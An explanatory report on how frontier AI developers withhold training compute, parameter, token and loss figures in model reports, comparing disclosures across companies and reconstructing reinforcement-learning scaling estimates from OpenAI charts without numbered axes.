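# Unlabeled axes and withheld figures in frontier AI model reports

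## What is a frontier model report, and in what ways can it withhold a figure?

In a frontier model report, a company that builds the most capable AI models describes what one or more of them can do, how it tested them, which dangers the tests found and which safeguards it has added. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these reports with their major releases, and some are well over a hundred pages long. Many leave out basic facts about how the company made the model, especially how much computation and text it used. Others show those facts only on charts whose axes have no numbers. Outside researchers, safety evaluators and governments use the reports to judge how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous a given model is, so they need to know what is missing and how much of it they can still work out.

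### Technical reports, system cards, model cards and risk reports

A *technical report* resembles a scientific paper. The developer's researchers write it, mainly for other researchers, and it describes how the model was built and how it scored on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A *system card* covers the model's risks in actual use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the technical report had an attached system card that covered bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and proliferation, among other risks. Developers now often publish only a system card and include the capability scores in it. A *model card* is a shorter sheet in a fairly fixed format that lists the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Companies use these names loosely, so one firm's model card may contain what another firm puts in a system card.

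The *risk report* is the newest kind. It argues how likely a company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and it can include models the company has never released. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot version about one model, Claude Opus 4, and asked an internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, to review it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*) wrote that the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long. That edition covered events up to July 15 of that year.

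In each of these documents, the developer describes its own model and chooses what to include. A customer may read it to judge the model's reliability, and a regulator to see whether a legal duty applies. Competitors look for clues to how the model works, which is one reason companies withhold figures. A few readers see more than the public does. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had access to a version with five passages that are missing from the public one.

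### The quantities in question

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, a *token* being a word or a piece of one. The model's *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes, counted in *FLOP* (floating-point operations). OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a table that ties the three together. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training triples that, because the model must also work backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust itself. The rule is therefore

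training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out the attention operation, which typically used less than a tenth of the total compute in the models OpenAI analyzed. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token, as GPT-3 did.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers or completed work. RL can change a model a lot even when its pretraining stays much the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but have capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a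 single number that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.

*Pretraining loss* measures how poorly a pretrained model predicts text that the developer kept out of the training data. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 in natural logarithms, or a "perplexity" of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on a sample of the company's own code, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Such values are hard to compare across companies because, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), they depend on the data and on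 how a model splits text into tokens.

Charts of these quantities usually need a *log axis*, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The smallest model in the GPT-3 paper took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and the largest took about 1,400 times as much. The smallest would be indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary axis, but a log axis with one centimeter per factor of ten would place the two a little over three centimeters apart.

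### From full tables to GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper gave parameters, tokens and FLOP for eight model sizes, and other developers were similarly open for a while. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists all three quantities in one table for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, so a reader could compare the companies directly. The largest entry was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3. When a developer publishes two of the three figures for a model of this kind, a reader can estimate the third with the rule above. For PaLM, dividing the compute by six times the parameters gives about 770 billion tokens.

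OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, including model size, or of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did not explain which details it was withholding from competitors and which from people who might do harm, which matters for deciding who else might see them. It said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report also gave many pages of results on what the model could do, including a score of 298 out of 400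 on a simulated bar exam.

A group of university researchers has tracked disclosure across the industry since then, scoring companies on 100 items they could disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it then fell to 40, and that training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. These averages are only a rough guide, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information instead of searching for it themselves, and in 2025 they changed the list of items and scored new companies. But some of the decline is clear, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025.

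In November 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

### Six forms of withholding

The simplest way to withhold a figure is to leave it out. The scoring sheet for GPT-4 in the 2024 index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), lists the size of the training data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI could have earned the point with a number rounded to one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". When a figure is omitted, the reader can only estimate it from other evidence. Omissions can also be easy to miss. OpenAI announced what it was leaving out of the GPT-4 report, but when a developer doesn't announce an omission, a reader will notice it only by comparing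 the document with a checklist.

A developer may instead give *a ratio without its base*. OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This could mean that the small models took up to 10²² FLOP, if GPT-4 took 10²⁵, or up to 10²¹, if GPT-4 took 10²⁴. Such ratios are still useful, because anyone who later learns the base can convert all of them into amounts.

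A *normalized axis* does the same for a whole chart. Every value on it is a multiple of an undisclosed reference value. On the GPT-4 report's chart of loss, for example, compute is shown as a multiple of GPT-4's own. Readers can see the ratios between the values and the shape of the curve, and can measure how much the loss fell for each tenfold increase in compute. They cannot plot it on the same axis as another company's curve, because they don't know the actual amount of compute at any point.

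An *unlabeled axis* names a quantity but gives no values or units, like the compute axes of the charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Readers can still see the order of the points and whether the trend climbs steadily or levels off. If the developer has marked the axis as logarithmic, a straight line means that each multiplication of compute by some fixed factor brought the same gain. Readers can't tell what that factor is unless they can work it out from the spacing of the tick marks. One centimeter might stand for a doubling of compute or a thousandfold increase, which would imply very different costs for further progress.

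With an *anonymized model*, the developer publishes measurements but conceals which model they describe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to a "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not plan to release it, even though it appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. thezvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5, but was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of the ECI. These figures show roughly how much stronger Model 2 is, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it to check them or find out why the lead is large on one measure and small on the other.

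Finally, a developer can make a *marked redaction*, removing a passage and showing that it has done so. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists section 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", between a section on security protection levels and another on the security of the model's parameters. Its position gives only a slight hint of its subject. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it made such cuts because the text would make misuse easier or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. A marked redaction tells the reader less about the missing figure than a normalized axis does, but it shows that a fuller document exists, so the reader can ask whether anyone independent has seen it and what they concluded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed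 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

### Why safety assessors want the figures

Some laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and without a published total, outsiders can only guess whether a model exceeds it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, most of which used less than 10²⁶ FLOP that year, as 机器之心 reported. Assessors also want to know whether progress comes from more compute or better methods, since a limit on compute would restrain only the progress that comes from compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from the losses of 13 OpenAI models that loss has been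 falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but losses and dates alone cannot show whether larger training runs or better methods are responsible. Compute and loss are also used to forecast the next model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders who have neither figure can only extend the trend in test scores. Assessors also need to know whether the developer ran a safety test hard enough, because a model's score can depend on its *inference compute*, the computation it uses while answering, and on how many attempts and which tools it gets. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in three measures of capability but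 not in a fourth, which is based on a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and suggested those tight conditions as one possible explanation. A low score on a test of hacking ability, for example, is reassuring only if the model had at least the time, attempts and tools that a determined attacker would give it.

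## Which compute, size and data figures do developers publish?

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute. It gave no exact figure for any of these for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Google, Anthropic and xAI do not give exact figures for their leading models either. They give dates, types of data source and an occasional lower bound. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot hide its size, but most of these developers say little about their data or total compute. A few smaller companies disclose nearly everything.

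### OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the training data in one sentence, stating that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of the training section explains in general terms how reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason, and gives no figure for compute, parameters, tokens or hardware. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, OpenAI ticked a box for more than 10 trillion text tokens and named one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as older models that generated synthetic training data.

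The top band, for more than 10 trillion tokens, has no upper limit, so it gives little information about scale. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 EU training-data summaries and finds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 in the same band as an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The next band down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the training sets of two models in it could differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

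When OpenAI launched the model, it said that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The number of chips isn't enough to calculate total compute, which also depends on how long the run lasted and how much of the chips' peak speed it achieved. Running the same chips at the same speed for 90 days would use three times as much compute as running them for 30. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) described the hardware as more than 100,000 server racks, which would mean over 7 million GPUs, since each rack of that type holds 72. However, the same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, giving the figure in GPUs.

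Of the four companies, xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, comes closest to giving a parameter count. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the model in a "1.5T-scale model family" without explaining what the 1.5 trillion refers to. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which covers the model that Grok 4.6 extends, puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. If the 1.5 trillion is the number of parameters, training on exactly 10 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if Grok used a tenth of them, the result would be 9 × 10²⁴. Either figure would be higher with more tokens. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model passed the legal threshold of 10²⁶.

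Google and Anthropic disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies the type of chip used, Google's own TPUs. For smaller updates, Google often refers readers to other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for example, refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture, training data, data processing and hardware. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

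The entries below for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and IBM are based on what Wan and colleagues found in 2025, as are Google's entries for compute, parameters and energy. Google's flagship model at the time was Gemini 2.5. An entry is marked "vague" if the developer gave only a lower bound, a type or an unexplained label.

| Developer and model | Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Data sources | Hardware | Energy |
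|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Absent | Absent | Vague: over 10 trillion | Vague: types, one dataset named | Vague: over 100,000 GPUs | Absent |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | Absent | Vague: "1.5T-scale" | Vague: over 10 trillion | Vague: types | Absent | Absent |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Absent | Absent | Vague: over 10 trillion | Vague: types | Vague: TPUs | Absent |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Vague: types | Absent | Absent |
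| DeepSeek, R1 (open) | Absent | Number | Number | Vague | Number | Absent |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (open) | Absent | Number | Number | Vague | Absent | Absent |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 (open) | Number | Number | Number | Named | Number | Number |

Developers are most forthcoming about the data cutoff, the date a model's training data ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. The dates don't all cover the same stages of training. xAI's date for Grok 4.6, January 2026, covers only pretraining, and a later stage used data from as late as June. OpenAI's date for Astra, August 6, 2026, covers all the training data and is only four weeks before the release.

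### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition appeared in December 2025. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use after release. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

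| Company and model | Weights | Total (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
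| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 32 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The data acquisition indicators cover where the data came from and on what terms, and the data properties indicators cover its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or recreate it. A company could earn a point without publishing a figure if it said that it lacked the information and named the supplier that has it. Companies that took part by writing their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because the method let them publish new information in those reports. They may also have been more open to begin with.

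Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed their training compute. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Its example shows that full disclosure is possible, but is weaker evidence that the largest developers could disclose as much without harming their business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it advertises trustworthiness to business customers, who may want to know about a model's data before building on it. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models probably used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, reveal the least about it. Google told them that its FLOP and parameter counts, combined with other details, could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods.

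IBM's breakdown also shows how much a single compute figure can leave out. IBM spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and everything after pretraining. The final pretraining run therefore accounts for only a fifth of the cost. This is why the index has separate questions about the compute used for the final run and for the whole project, including experiments.

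### How much of the fall is real?

Much of the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

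About two thirds of the 17-point fall in the index's average score comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies in both editions lost an average of only about five or six points. This estimate uses Wan and colleagues' exact changes for eight of them and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which shows that the ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) scored an average of 21.5.

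Mistral accounts for most of the remaining decline. It lost 37 points after it stopped writing its own report and switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one. The other eight companies lost about two points on average, but some scores changed much more. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Nobody has rescored the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, so the effect of the stricter indicators cannot be separated from real changes in what the companies published.

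Better evidence of decline comes from companies that disclosed information one year but not the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no size for its next flagship model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

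One of the losses that Wan and colleagues list is less clearly a loss. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million chip-hours on H100s but not the number of chips. The second figure is more useful for estimating training compute, because chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the length of the run. Multiplying the chip-hours by the 700 watts that an H100 can draw also gives a rough energy figure of about 5.2 gigawatt-hours before cooling, although Meta earned no point for energy.

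### What downloadable weights reveal

When a developer releases a model's weights, it publishes the trained parameters and enough information about the architecture to run the model. Anyone can then count the parameters and layers. If the model activates only some of its parameters for each token, those can be counted too. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion for each token.

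A model's weights do not record the data or compute used to train it. Training adjusts each parameter repeatedly and keeps only the final value, so the weights file contains no list of training texts and no token count. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes fifteen times as much pretraining compute as one of the same design trained on 1 trillion, but the two files are the same size. The file also does not show how much compute went into experiments, abandoned runs or reinforcement learning. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a passage, which is evidence that the passage was in the training data, but they cannot recover the whole collection this way.

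Developers decide whether to publish the size of their training data, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported about 15 trillion tokens of text and images for its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to Maynard. That figure and the number of parameters used per token are enough for a rough estimate of pretraining compute. Google has become less open. Gemma 4 is the first generation of its open-weight family to come without token counts, according to Kili Technology, a company that sells data labeling. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* page, about a related model from June 2026, lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed".

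In the index, the five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones average 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, average 30. Releasing the weights directly earns only a handful of points, because most of the indicators concern data, testing, safeguards and what happens after release. Alibaba earned nothing on the indicators for risks or for safeguards built into the model, and DeepSeek earned nothing on usage data or on monitoring after release. Some of this information is harder for open-weight developers to collect, because they cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. But that does not explain the low scores on data sources, because every developer knows where its data came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing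 their sources.

### What a reader can check from a data paragraph

Authors cannot tell from OpenAI's data summary whether it trained Astra on a particular book. OpenAI gives the types of website it crawled, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, but does not name the sites. The summary is more useful to website owners because it names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so they can check their sites' records for its visits and block further ones. They can also search Common Crawl for their pages, although OpenAI's filters may have removed any they find there. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and does not explain the earlier material. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

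Data descriptions are also a poor guide to *contamination*, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data and inflate a model's score. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. A cutoff date can rule out contamination only for tests written after it, and only if it covers every stage of training. A coding test published in March 2026 would postdate Grok 4.6's pretraining data but could still have entered its later training. Astra's cutoff date of August 6 leaves very few tests that are certain to be new to it.

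xAI gave Grok 4.6 extra training on anonymized records of how people work in Cursor, a coding tool. The first benchmark in xAI's card is CursorBench, which Cursor ran itself and which consists of tasks resembling real work in Cursor. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8%, the highest of the models tested. The card doesn't report how much the training data overlaps with the benchmark, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead would carry over to other coding tools. The score doesn't show that the model had seen the answers, and Cursor's users may want a model trained this way.

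Developers usually say that they filtered hazardous content from the data for "quality and safety". OpenAI adds that its methods for removing illegal material may include keyword rules, matching against known files and automated classifiers. But much dangerous material is legal, including published virology methods and code that exploits security flaws. To judge a filter, an assessor would need to know which subjects it targeted and how much it removed and missed. OpenAI says that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Neither Astra's data summary nor the training section of its system card says whether OpenAI tried to keep any hacking material out of the training data.

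## What can be read from a reinforcement learning chart without numbers on its axis?

OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3 show test scores rising with more reinforcement learning (RL) compute, but none gives the amount. A reader can still work out how much each tenfold increase raised the score. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used this to argue that RL would soon become too expensive to scale much further. His arithmetic describes the charts well but is a weaker guide to RL in general, because the charts cover a single mathematics contest, and studies with real units on their axes have found very different rates of progress.

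### Three charts from OpenAI

The loss chart in the GPT-4 report has numbers on both axes. The vertical axis gives the final loss on OpenAI's own code, in bits per word. The horizontal axis gives training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, with ticks that go down from 1 by factors of 100 to "100p", or one ten-billionth. A dotted line shows the curve OpenAI fitted to the smaller models, and GPT-4's point lies almost on it.

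OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, has two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The model gets one attempt at each problem. The left chart plots accuracy against compute used during reinforcement learning, and the right one against compute used while answering. OpenAI marked both horizontal axes "log scale" but left out the numbers.

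Log axes often have small tick marks at 2, 3, 4 and so on times each power of ten. The marks crowd together before each new power, so a reader can count the factors of ten on an axis without numbers. Ord read each o1 axis as covering almost exactly two factors of ten. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a similar pair of charts. Ord reproduces a version from that year with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms his reading.

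The third chart comes from OpenAI's April 2025 launch video for o3. It plots o1 and o3 on the same logarithmic compute axis, where o1's points cover three factors of ten and o3's points cover a fourth. The vertical axis again shows AIME accuracy, but on a different version of the test. Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what the chart shows.

### What a missing unit removes

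Suppose a score rises in a straight line on a log axis:

score = p + g × log₁₀(C),

where C is compute in FLOP and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. A normalized axis shows x = C / R instead, where R is the secret reference value. Since log₁₀(C) = log₁₀(x) + log₁₀(R), the line becomes

score = [p + g × log₁₀(R)] + g × log₁₀(x).

R affects only the constant in brackets, so it shifts the whole line sideways without changing the slope g. Readers can still work out g from the chart. They can also work out ratios between amounts of compute, because R cancels out.

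The same is true of the curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, L = aCᵇ + c, in which the loss L falls toward a floor c as compute C grows. Replacing C with R × x gives L = (aRᵇ)xᵇ + c. The exponent b and the floor c stay the same, and only a can't be recovered. A competitor could learn from the chart how quickly the loss was falling and roughly where it would level off, but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

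Without ticks on the compute axis, a reader can't even calculate the slope. A line that climbs 33 points across the chart gains 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute if the axis covers a hundredfold increase, but only 8.25 if it covers a ten-thousandfold increase. If two charts share the same unknown scale, a reader can still tell that one slope is twice the other.

| What a reader can recover | Axis in FLOP | Normalized axis | Log tick marks without numbers | No ticks or numbers |
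|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio between two amounts of compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain per tenfold increase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of compute | Yes | No | No | No |

### Ord's calculation

On the left-hand o1 chart, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per factor of ten. At this rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times more compute. On the o3 chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten. That is 15.5 points per factor of ten, which implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60-point gain. On the right-hand o1 chart, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per factor of ten. Ord treated the RL slope as half the inference slope, which gives 15 points per factor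 of ten and his round figure of 10,000 times more RL compute.

No score can exceed 100%, but a straight line would rise from 88% to 103.5% with another tenfold increase after o3. An S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% avoids this problem and changes Ord's result only slightly, as the last column below shows.

| Chart | Score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | Same, S-curve |
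|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times | 100 times |

If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, then a tenfold increase in RL compute has about the same effect as a √10-fold (roughly threefold) increase in inference compute. Ord checked this against OpenAI's charts of score against answer length. They show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase. But Ord inferred that increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 is not independent support for the rule.

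Ord then estimated how much more RL would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, suggest that 100 times more training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL. This estimate is the weakest step in his argument, because it would drop to 10,000 times if 100 times more training matched only 100 times more inference. A millionfold increase is also far outside the range of either chart.

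### Does the o3 axis show RL compute?

Ord's reading of the o3 chart depends on the axis showing RL compute alone. Epoch AI considers this likely because an axis showing total training compute would make little sense. The earliest o1 version on the chart would then have used a ten-thousandth of o3's total, so its training would have stopped very early in pretraining. Yet that version scored around 25% on AIME, while GPT-4o, which had finished pretraining, scored only about 10%. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining unfinished.

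The size of the range also suggests that the axis shows RL compute rather than total compute. Models trained from the same pretrained base all include the same pretraining compute in their totals, so if RL compute grew 10,000-fold until it equaled pretraining compute, the total would only double. A series of RL runs could therefore hardly span four orders of magnitude on an axis of total compute. In *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, OpenAI also presented o3 as the result of scaling RL and wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

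Even so, the chart doesn't show how much compute o1 or o3 used. Epoch looked for clues in models whose developers had disclosed more, and estimated that DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached comparable scores with around 10²³. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning also did well, with less than 10²⁰. Both had already been trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, which may have reduced the RL they needed. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a developer used. Epoch concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less RL compute than the total compute of the largest training runs, which was over 10²⁶ FLOP. It also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts training compute for these models.

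### How well the readings hold up

Small errors in reading scores off a chart cause large errors in the estimated compute. If the o1 scores were really 30% and 69%, going from 20% to 80% would take about 1,200 times as much RL compute. If they were 36% and 63%, it would take 28,000 times as much. The o3 chart is better evidence because it covers almost all of that range.

A more serious problem is that RL and inference compute tend to rise together. RL teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning, so a later point on the training chart may be higher partly because the model wrote more before answering. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, RL added 6 points at the same answer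 length, and longer answers added another 28. The corresponding gains were 4 and 45 points on an imitation of AIME, and 9 and 15 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

OpenAI's statement about o3 raises the same problem. By Ord's rule, ten times as much inference adds about 30 points. If o3's points on the chart included such an increase, only 32 of the 62 points would remain for RL, or 8 per factor of ten. RL would then look even less efficient than Ord estimated. But crediting those 30 points to inference alone would be misleading, because RL taught the model to use the extra tokens.

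OpenAI also chose which runs and which test to show. Ord knew of no RL training curves from the company on any other benchmark, and gains vary widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the improvement from reasoning as an equivalent increase in compute, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. A line through both o1 and o3 also includes any gains from better data or training methods between the two models, not just those from more RL compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 curve is stronger evidence in this respect, because the company made its prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

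Readers also can't tell much about a method from the straightness of its line, because a sophisticated method and plain repetition can produce the same shape. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, describes a test in which researchers let models attempt problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The results also looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80% when plotted against the number of attempts on a log axis.

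### RL studies with units on the axis

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured RL compute in GPU-hours. In a project at Meta that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they trained models on math problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They fitted the results with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

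R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

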